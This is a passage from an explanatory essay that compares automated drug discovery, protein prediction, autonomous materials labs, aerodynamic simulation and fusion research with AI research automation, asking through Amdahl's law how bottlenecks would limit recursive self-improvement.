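# Whether lessons from automating natural science carry over to automating AI research

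## The comparison and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The companies that do most of this work have begun to delegate parts of it to AI systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one) now write and run code at these companies, fix the software that experiments depend on, and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose ideas and test them, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI, calls this growing delegation of research and development (R&D) "AI R&D automation".

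No company has reported running the whole AI research process without people, so estimates of how fast it would go have to rely partly on other fields. Forecasters call a group of past cases that they treat as similar to the current one a reference class. The two obvious reference classes for AI research are mathematics and laboratory biology, and they suggest different speeds. Mathematics needs little besides thought, and a computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a suitable formal language, so faster mathematicians would more or less mean faster progress. In laboratory biology, cells grow at their own rate, so a biologist who thought ten times faster would spend much of the time gained waiting for experiments to finish. Progress in AI could speed up sharply if AI research automates as mathematics does, but the gain would be much smaller if it automates as biology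 does, however clever the AI researchers became.

The question matters more for AI research than for a field such as chemistry, because AI research produces the systems that would be doing the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Authors disagree about how much automation the term requires. The AI Security Institute reserves it for the case in which no human intervention is needed, while Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, applies it to the present, when AI systems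 speed up the work of human staff.

If this process happened quickly, people would have less time to notice and respond to dangerous abilities, and would understand less about how their own systems came about. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) raise both concerns in *When AI Builds AI*. The report is based on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

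### What the research produces

Most current AI comes from machine learning, which a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center defines as having models learn patterns from data rather than follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. *Understanding AI*, a plain-language guide, compares training to a loop that runs many times and shifts the parameters slightly on each pass. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots and coding agents, is trained on huge amounts of text, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word.

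Models come in different sizes. Meta, for example, has released versions of its Llama model with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Larger models generally need more compute, or computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips. A company has to divide its compute among trying out ideas (experimental compute), the final training run of a new model, and serving its users. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and only a few companies can afford to train one.

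### One project in each kind of science

In one hypothetical project, a machine learning researcher suspects that a language model learns better if it is trained on easy texts before hard ones. In another, a biologist in a wet lab (a laboratory that handles living cells and chemicals) suspects that yeast without a certain gene tolerates more alcohol.

| Stage | Machine learning project | Wet-lab project |
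|---|---|---|
| Idea | Easy texts first will lower the model's errors | Removing the gene will raise tolerance to alcohol |
| Building the test | Write code that ranks texts by difficulty and feeds them to the model in that order | Obtain materials, cut the gene out of living cells, grow colonies, read their DNA to confirm the edit |
| Running it | Train small models with and without the new order, several of each, because chance affects every run | Grow edited and unedited yeast at several alcohol levels, in several separate cultures, because chance affects these too |
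| Judging the result | Measure how well each model predicts text it has not seen, then score it on standard tests (benchmarks) | Measure growth, rule out contamination and faulty instruments, compare the strains |
| Going larger | Repeat the comparison on a much bigger model, at far greater cost in compute | Move from a flask to an industrial tank, where conditions differ |

Either researcher then starts again with a new idea, usually suggested by the last result. This cycle of having an idea, building a test, running it, judging the result and choosing the next step is the research loop. AI companies tend to split it between two jobs. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide how to divide compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor runs to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and gather data. At the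 time of the workshop, AI systems seemed to help most with the engineering.

The machine learning project happens entirely inside computers. Its researcher can save a run halfway, look at any number in the model, copy the experiment to a hundred machines or restart it from an earlier point, none of which is possible with a flask of yeast. But the two projects also have much in common. Random variation makes the results of both harder to read, and both end with an expensive step that may overturn what the cheaper steps seemed to show. In both, the researcher also has to wait for experiments to finish. The chips determine how long a training run takes, so a researcher who thinks faster still waits just as long for it to finish.

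### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from another science carries over to AI research only if that science sped up, or failed to speed up, because of a feature that AI research shares, so pointing out a single resemblance between the two fields proves very little. If AI research lacks that feature, the difference may be a reason to expect the opposite result.

Whether a lesson from another field carries over to AI research depends on why that field sped up. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts cannot reason their way to an answer and have to experiment, using each result to design the next attempt. They suggest that this need for "serial experimentation" may matter less where researchers can train systems in simulation, as roboticists already do for many tasks, or automate physical experiments, as the "self-driving labs" of materials science have started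 to. If simulation sped up robotics, AI research would seem well placed to speed up too, since its experiments already run on computers. But any speedup in robotics might have come from something else, such as cheaper hardware. Or simulation might help mainly because it costs much less than a real experiment, a saving that AI researchers don't get when the experiment is a training run for a large model.

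AI research could therefore resemble mathematics while someone is writing the code and biology while someone is waiting for the large run, so it need not be grouped as a whole with either field.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer science shows how much the slow stages matter. Toner and colleagues describe Amdahl's law as the observation that speeding up some parts of a system brings diminishing returns, because the other parts come to set the pace. In numbers, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

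speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and coding and 50 spent waiting for experiments. If AI systems make the thinking and coding ten times faster, that part takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so speeding up only that part can at most double the project's speed. A project can become ten times faster only if the part that AI speeds up accounts for at least 90 per cent of the original time.

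Linch gives the same point a historical form: if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time. (Much of that project consisted of building and running plants to produce uranium and plutonium.)

The formula assumes that *p* stays fixed and that the stages happen one after another. Both assumptions may fail in real research. A better researcher might choose experiments well enough to need only half as many, or find a smaller experiment that answers the same question, which would shorten the waiting too. A laboratory with spare chips can also run many experiments at once. Because *p* is a share of time, it can't be inferred from the fraction of a company's code that AI systems write.

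### The case for fast automation

The argument that AI research will automate quickly, and that progress will then speed up a great deal, needs five premises.

1. The experiments are digital. Testing an idea means running code on chips, so an AI system can set up the test without hands or a laboratory. Digital experiments also offer high observability, which is to say that researchers can record, inspect and replay much of what went on inside them.
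2. Results can be checked cheaply. Deciding whether a result is correct, or an improvement real, is called verification. For a formal proof it is exact. For a new training method it is mostly statistical: the new models have to beat the old ones by more than luck would explain, on a measure that tracks what the researcher cares about.
3. Small-scale results carry to large scale. Researchers call this scale transfer. With it, a company can try thousands of ideas on small models and spend heavily only on the winners. Without it, each idea needs a test at a size that few budgets allow more than once or twice.
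4. Thinking and coding, rather than compute, people or physical data, limit progress. The stage or input that limits the speed of the whole is the bottleneck, and this premise places it in cognitive labour, the kind of work that AI systems can take over. In the terms of Amdahl's law, *p* is large.
5. The results make the researchers better. A hardier yeast does not improve the biologist who bred it. A better model can replace the one that helped to build it, and start the next round of research from a higher level.

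How the case fails depends on which premise is false. Digital experiments, easy checking and scale transfer let each round of research finish quickly and use few resources. But if compute is the bottleneck, faster rounds mostly leave more experiments waiting for chips. If only the fifth premise fails, AI research still gets faster, but the speedup doesn't lead to further speedups. Even if all five hold, progress keeps accelerating on its own only if each improvement speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of the next one slows it down.

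The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a short statement of the optimistic view, assumes that AI research consists largely of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and that much of this reduces to software engineering.

### Who expects what

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong opinions fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and AI far more capable than people, a view they illustrate with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and others. The other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some key areas, as in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Larsen and Kapoor both took part in the workshop, and Larsen also co-wrote the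 report.

Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The report describes four, which Amdahl's formula helps to distinguish. In the "explosion" picture, AI systems take over an ever larger share of the work, obstacles fall as progress speeds up, and *p* climbs towards 1, with productivity gains of tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the "fizzle" picture, the share rises in the same way, but a given amount of research input yields too little new capability to keep the process going. In the picture named after Amdahl's law, *p* stops rising and people stay closely involved because, for example, AI systems can write code and run experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres. In the "expanding pie" picture, people repeatedly discover that further progress needs some new kind of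 contribution that AI systems cannot yet make, so research may go very fast and still depend on people.

Outside the workshop, Eth and Davidson (2025) make the argument from feedback most fully in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They think a runaway loop could produce extremely fast progress, though limited compute for experiments and the time needed for training might slow it. Linch directly compares AI research with mathematics. He observes that AI systems can solve some very hard mathematical problems but cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business, yet METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates that progress at the AI company Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. He infers that AI research must be closer to a well-defined field such as mathematics than to entrepreneurship, which calls for all-round ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in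 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck but allows that one may turn up or that the estimates may be wrong.

On the other side, Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI tools are making AI research much easier and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that this leads to a "fast takeoff", a sudden and self-driven leap in ability. Naam (2026) argues the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The dispute is partly about diminishing returns. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, pessimists point out that each step in reliability, from 90 to 99 per cent and then to 99.9, tends to take about ten times more compute. Optimists answer that better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given result, citing an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the gain is roughly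 fourfold a year.

The AI Security Institute takes a position between the two camps. In its primer, it accepts that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It told the British prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that this remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Inc. Russia's summary of the letter lists three things that could slow progress: scarce compute, a shortage of new training data, and the failure of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Shortages of compute or data would count against the fourth premise, and trouble interpreting ambiguous results would count against the second.

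New data from inside the companies may not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A person who expects slow progress takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while a person who expects fast progress blames poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI systems take over more tasks, a doubter can reply that these were the easiest to specify and check. If no serious bottleneck has appeared so far, either none exists or it has not yet slowed progress. The main reason to look at the older sciences is that some of their bottlenecks have had time to appear.

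## What automating the natural sciences has shown

AI systems have already taken over single stages of research in drug discovery, protein science and materials science. Each field shows what happened to the other stages.

### Faster drug design, equally long trials

Drug development usually starts with finding a target, such as a protein involved in the disease, and a molecule that acts on it. Researchers then test the molecule in animals, followed by three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a larger group. AI has mostly sped up the search for targets and molecules.

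The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI software at the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine identified the protein TNIK as the target and designed a molecule to block it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years, and Phase I began in 2021. A Phase IIa trial with 71 patients followed. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, the volume of air patients could forcibly breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres among those taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres among those taking a placebo.

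Phase III will be much slower. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a trial with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September, the trial's lead investigator expected approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, under favourable conditions. That would be in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after Phase I began. The whole project would have taken roughly 13 years with discovery at the usual pace, and should take roughly 10 with AI. Making discovery three times faster therefore makes the whole project about 1.3 times faster, roughly in line with Amdahl's law.

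AI could still help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Companies would need fewer trials for each approved drug, even if every trial took as long as before. The evidence for this is mixed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, another review, reports that nearly 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules pass Phase I, compared with 40 to 65 per cent historically. In Phase II, where a drug has to show that it works, about 40 per cent pass, which is no better than the historical average. Some researchers dispute even the Phase I gain, because most AI projects deal with well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The sample is also small. Of 75 such molecules that had entered trials since 2015, 67 were still in trials in 2023.

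### AlphaFold and its stock of measurements

In protein science, AI made many slow measurements unnecessary. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and until recently the only reliable way to learn the shape was to make the protein and measure it. *Does AI speed up research?*, by futureecon and Iyer, recounts how this changed in 2020 at CASP, a competition to predict shapes that the organisers have not yet released. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, averaged in the high 80s to low 90s, while the best entries of the 2010s had scored around 60. Researchers now have over 200 million predicted structures. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. By 2020, laboratories had solved about 170,000 structures over some 50 years. A field without such an archive can't expect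 the same success from better models alone. AlphaFold also didn't speed up the laboratory work of producing a protein, though it helped researchers decide which proteins were worth producing.

### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, automates almost the whole research loop for one kind of chemistry, making inorganic powders. According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), it can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Researchers supply a list of target compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes propose ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine,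 which records a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with those of known and predicted compounds. If the target makes up half of the product or less, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

The A-Lab carried out 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and the team reported making 41 of its 58 target compounds. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which many readers took to mean that the compounds were new to science.

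In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's published X-ray patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. For 18 of them, the proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very badly. For eight, the team had analysed the data with a different structure from the one it had predicted. The software had identified three correctly, but chemists had already reported those compounds.

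The most common error, in 24 of the 36, concerned the positions of the atoms. The A-Lab took its targets from a database in which every element in a crystal has its own fixed positions, because the database's calculations can't represent a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. In real crystals, elements often share positions at random, and chemists already knew shared-position versions of many of the targets. Leeman and colleagues saw no evidence in the patterns that the atoms were arranged as predicted, so they thought it more likely that the robots had made the known versions. Five of the claimed discoveries were related to Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

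Better software would not have settled all of these cases, because some elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the sorted and unsorted crystals give almost the same pattern. A chemist would need another kind of measurement to tell them apart.

Gerbrand Ceder, whose group ran the A-Lab, replied that a human could no doubt do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, as Chemistry World reported. In January 2026 the team published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and rechecked the other 40 by hand. Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 of these and judged four inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues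 examined.)

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a version of the target in which elements share positions in the crystal, because the recipe produced the right composition. Leeman and colleagues argue that this version is often just a known material. Both groups could be right about the same powder, because the A-Lab's automatic analysis may have been good enough to choose the next recipe but too weak to establish a discovery. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the paper. Journals are slow, so that delay exaggerates the work involved, but people did have to recheck the diffraction patterns by hand.

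### Grants, approvals and mice

In many fields, laboratory work takes up only part of a project's time. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that current AI does almost nothing to shorten the main delays in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if the funder approves it at all. Ethics committees must approve work on people and animals, and universities negotiate over sharing data and materials. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases researchers must then wait for the mice to age. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses took 5 per cent of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 per cent.

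Blekhman uses the 5 per cent as an illustration and doesn't measure the real share. Some of the delays can also overlap with other work. A laboratory can apply for its next grant while it works on the current one, so an 18-month wait need not hold up research for 18 months. Waiting for mice is harder to avoid if the next experiment depends on what happens to them.

A reader's comment under Blekhman's essay describes how practical constraints can change an experiment. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. It proposed a test with material from the retina and freshly taken retinal cells, but the laboratory used beads and a standard cell line, which were quicker and easier to get. The commenter adds that if AI systems generate candidates faster than laboratories can test them, laboratories will test a smaller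 fraction, chosen by the AI system's own ranking.

Changing the rules could remove many institutional delays, but not biological ones. Blekhman wants funders to decide within weeks and universities to speed up their reviews, and thinks this would help most projects more than faster data analysis would.

### Which limits depend on physical matter

Blekhman is writing about today's AI tools. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of a far stronger system, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to direct laboratory experiments. Yet he predicts that such AI would speed up biology only tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He lists five factors that limit what more intelligence can achieve, and some have little to do with physical matter.

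- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and that part of the limit is physical. But Amodei also points out that many experiments have to happen in sequence, each building on the last, which is true of any experimental science. For AI research, the counterpart of laboratory time is compute.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Any experimental science can run short of data. How much it costs to get more depends on the field, and a digital experiment may be far cheaper than a new accelerator.
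- Intrinsic complexity. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now. The difficulty is mathematical, so it would remain if the three bodies existed only in a computer.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. They depend mostly on who might come to harm. A small language model needs no protection of the kind that a patient does, though a government could still restrict experiments on AI for other reasons.
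- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Computers are subject to these laws too, so digital experiments don't escape them.

Moving experiments onto computers removes the wait for cells and animals, and many of the rules that protect living subjects no longer apply. Researchers still need data and still have to do some experiments in sequence, and complex systems remain unpredictable.

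Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. AI might, for example, find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that they could come ten times as often with more talented researchers. His reasons include that the same few people tend to make these discoveries and that many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Neither reason is conclusive, since the people who make several discoveries may also have better-equipped laboratories, and missed opportunities are easier to see afterwards.

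In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says that AI may well help to build more powerful AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be so confident about the limits, because AI systems could put many times more thought into getting round them than our civilisation has spent on any topic.

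### Making the experiment itself faster

Robots can increase the number of experiments without making any single one shorter. The A-Lab could heat dozens of samples at once, but each still spent four hours at full temperature, and slow reactions contributed to 11 of the 17 failures that Szymanski and colleagues describe. The team obtained two more compounds by regrinding samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025) describes a robotic laboratory that makes, purifies and measures seven materials from five very different classes. This is evidence that robots can handle different kinds of materials, but not that they can finish each reaction sooner.

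Software let the A-Lab avoid some experiments. It recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, and skipped any recipe whose outcome it could work out from those records. This could cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80 per cent. Amdahl's formula doesn't account for such savings because it holds *p* fixed.

The best example of a shorter experimental cycle comes from Capable, a San Francisco start-up. According to Blekhman, it announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours, with tests in cells and mice. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It also set up rapid synthesis and quality control, and is now hiring engineers to add more robots. Blekhman counts only one of the system's six modules, drug design, as AI, and concludes that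 the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory. That seems a little too strong, since a one-day cycle also needs a design step that takes much less than a day.

The 24-hour figure is the company's own claim, and Blekhman cites no published data for it. A test that ends within a day can only detect effects that appear within a day, so it can't replace a year of treatment in patients with scarred lungs. If the claim is accurate, much of the usual delay in early drug testing comes from queues, approvals and handovers that a company can pay to remove. Some other sciences have gone further and replaced physical experiments with simulation.

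| Lesson | Case | Feature it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up one stage moves the delay to the next | Rentosertib: discovery about three times faster, the whole project about 1.3 times | A trial has to last long enough for the drug's effects to appear in patients |
| Success needed a large stock of costly measurements | AlphaFold: about 170,000 measured structures by 2020, from 50 years of work | New data are slow and expensive to produce, so the model depends on what a field has already collected |
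| An automated laboratory can produce results faster than people can establish that they are right | A-Lab: 353 experiments in 17 days, and a correction more than two years after publication | One measurement can fit several explanations, and choosing between them takes expert judgement or further tests |
| Institutions, approvals and physical handling set the pace | Biomedical research: 12 to 18 months for a grant, many months to breed mice | Experiments need outside money, permission to use living subjects, and people or robots to handle materials |

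## Sciences that moved their experiments into simulation

A simulation uses equations to calculate what a physical system would do. If the equations are accurate enough, an engineer can test a design without building it. Fields that work this way lie between mathematics and laboratory science, because their experiments run on a computer but the results have to hold for a physical object. Their history shows how much a field gains when its experiments move onto a computer.

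### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Aircraft designers measure the forces on scale models in wind tunnels. Since the 1970s, Boeing has also used computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which typically divides the air around an aircraft into small cells and calculates how it flows between them. Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 in 1980 and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, according to *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (2006), a Boeing director's statement to a US Senate subcommittee. The 11 wings took fewer people and less time to design, and the tunnel results matched the predictions. As the number of wings fell, the number of CFD runs grew to 4 and then 60 times its starting level, according to a chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008). An earlier Boeing press release (2003) gave the 767's total as "more than 50" wing configurations, so the exact ratio is uncertain,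 but the drop is large on either count.

Most of this gain came in cruise, when the air mostly follows the surface of the wing. When an airliner lands with its flaps out, or pulls up sharply, the air breaks away from the wing and becomes turbulent, which standard CFD handles badly. *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, a NASA study (Malik and Bushnell, 2012), cites an industry survey in which CFD helped cut tunnel hours for cruise conditions by about half. But the study puts cruise design at less than 20 per cent of the aerodynamic work on a large airliner. Even if all the cruise work had halved, not just the tunnel hours, the aerodynamic work as a whole would have become only about 1.1 times faster.

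Malik and Bushnell describe an experiment that shows the problem with turbulence. Air flows over a smooth hump, breaks away from the surface and settles back onto it further along. Three widely used turbulence models all predicted that it would settle at the same place, which made the detached region about 50 per cent too long. A more detailed method came very close to the measurement, but it needs too much computing power for routine work on a whole aircraft. Boeing engineers had the opposite problem, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a US government supercomputing centre. Their simulation of a test wing gave three different solutions for the same flight condition, and they needed other evidence to tell which one matched real airflow.

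Wind tunnels can also be faster than CFD. A tunnel can measure a model at a range of angles to the wind in a few minutes. At the time of the NASA study, computing the same results with CFD would have taken tens of thousands to a million processor hours, with doubtful accuracy. Tunnel tests for a typical new aircraft produce 500,000 to a million data points. Engineers came to use the two methods together, although some critics in the 1980s had predicted the end of the wind tunnel, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University.

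Regulators still want physical tests as well as simulations. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), who include staff from Boeing, Airbus and NASA, write in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* that certification remains "fundamentally built upon physical testing". Regulators have accepted simulation for some small changes, such as adding an antenna cover to an already certified aircraft. Aerospace America reports that for many other requirements, the models are not accurate enough to replace flight tests, and nobody knows how large their errors are.

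### Chips, cars and nuclear weapons

Chip designers use circuit simulators to calculate the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone makes it. If they find an error only after manufacture, the factory has to make the chip again, which can take months. Faster chips run the simulators faster, so computers have helped design better computers for decades. But the simulators rely on measurements of real transistors, and faster simulation doesn't shorten the time the factory takes to produce a test chip.

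Car makers simulate crashes so that they can change a part and repeat the collision without wrecking another prototype. They still crash real cars with instrumented dummies to check the simulations and to satisfy safety authorities. Malik and Bushnell note that car companies have also built new wind tunnels, mainly to study noise, even though they use computational fluid dynamics heavily.

Nuclear weapons research moved to simulation because full tests were no longer allowed. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. According to *National Ignition Facility*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), President Clinton announced in July 1993 that the country would no longer test, and the Department of Energy set up a programme to certify the weapons by other means. This case therefore provides little evidence about speed, but it does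 show that physical experiments remain useful even when nobody can test the whole device. Scientists check their weapons models against laboratory experiments that reproduce some of the conditions in an explosion. Officials told the GAO that only experiments with ignition, a fusion reaction that releases at least as much energy as the lasers put in, could settle some uncertainties about ageing weapons.

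### The ignition that simulations predicted too early

The United States built the National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, largely for such experiments. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) explains how it works. NIF's 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small gold cylinder, which gives off X-rays that heat a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel inside it. The capsule's surface blows off, driving the rest inwards until the hydrogen nuclei fuse.

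The first attempt at ignition was due in late 2010. According to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012), the laboratory missed its 30 September 2012 deadline for achieving ignition. JASON, a group of independent scientific advisers, had judged in 2005 that ignition by 2010 was unlikely, and other independent experts told the GAO in 2010 that the first attempt would probably fail.

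Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised the views of outside reviewers for the Department of Energy. The best simulations had predicted that the capsules would ignite, or at least that fusion would noticeably heat the fuel, but the main measure of progress towards ignition reached only a tenth of its target. The reviewers praised the laser and traced the failure to capsules and cylinders that didn't behave as the models predicted. Crandall and Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, describe four main errors.

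- The X-rays drove the capsule less efficiently than expected. To match the measurements, researchers had to adjust the simulated X-rays by hand, by up to 60 per cent. Better data on the capsule material later reduced this correction to about 20 per cent.
- Material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel too early. Fusion output fell sharply once the capsule imploded faster than 300 kilometres per second, and the goal was 370.
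- The X-rays pushed harder on some parts of the capsule than on others, which distorted the core more than expected.
- A thin plastic membrane, which held the capsule in place before the shot, disturbed the implosion much more than expected.

*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later analysis of a shot from March 2012. In that analysis, adding only the membrane to the simulation cut the fusion output fifteenfold, and adding only the uneven X-rays cut it about eightfold.

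More computing power alone would not have corrected these errors. Osolin reports that simulations of the early shots overestimated the output by a factor of 3 to 10, even when researchers ran them afterwards, in three dimensions and at high resolution. Further experiments showed which effects the simulations lacked. With those effects included, the simulated output for the March 2012 shot was 1.5 times the measured output, compared with 15 times in the best earlier two-dimensional simulations. But the researchers already knew the measured output by then, so this result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

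The laboratory achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy using 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Over the previous decade, it had changed the timing of the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, made the capsules larger and raised the laser's energy.

This time Kustowski and colleagues had estimated beforehand a 48 per cent chance of success, compared with 7 per cent for a design from August 2021. They ran about 30,000 simulations of capsules with different flaws and trained a neural network to approximate the results quickly. They used the network to work out which flaws best explained the measurements from the August 2021 shot and several attempts to repeat it, then applied the same range of flaws to the new design. One success is only weak evidence about whether 48 per cent was the right figure, though the team reports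 that later shots with the new design also fitted the predictions.

The physics models were still wrong three years later. Swadling, Farmer and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF*, report that fusion peaks 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than the simulations predict. They varied the cylinder's windows, its gas and the capsule in turn, and the mismatch in the X-rays stayed much the same. They now suspect that the error is in the part of the model that describes how hot matter absorbs and emits X-rays. The laboratory had therefore reached ignition by combining its models with corrections from real shots, before it had fixed the models themselves.

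### More experiments and few ways to check them

In both aviation and fusion, simulated experiments multiplied while physical ones stayed scarce. Kustowski and colleagues could run 30,000 simulations, but the facility fires only about ten full-scale fuel shots a year. Crandall's reviewers worried that the simulations differed so much from the measurements that they were of limited use for choosing the next experiments, which is a serious problem when there are so few shots.

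Validation, or checking a simulation against reality, therefore becomes the bottleneck. Malik and Bushnell found that engineers increasingly used wind tunnels to calibrate CFD rather than to predict flight directly. They also concluded that engineers would need extra tunnel tests to develop better turbulence models and build confidence in them. At a 2001 workshop, different groups used CFD to predict the drag of the same aircraft, and their answers had a standard deviation of 35 drag counts (a count is a very small unit of drag). Results from different wind tunnels varied by about 4 counts, and designers wanted an accuracy of 1. Finer grids, better methods and more experience helped improve the predictions at later workshops.

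Calculations sped up far more than aircraft development did. Between the early 1960s and the NASA study, computers became about ten million times faster. Yet Garrett said the industry developed a new airliner only about once a decade, and hoped that better simulation would shorten that interval. Raj (2020), in *Evolution of ACA*, recalls a conversation at an engineers' party in 1991 in which someone answered "zero" when asked how many more rounds of design the team behind the YF-22, a prototype fighter, could fit in thanks to better CFD.

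Boeing used part of the gain from simulation to make better aircraft, for example by comparing many shapes for a quieter engine before testing any of them. Developing an aircraft also took more work, because new certification rules and computerised flight controls required more data. The rate at which new airliners appear also depends on demand and money, so it is only a rough measure of how fast the research went.

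### When a digital experiment is not a simulation

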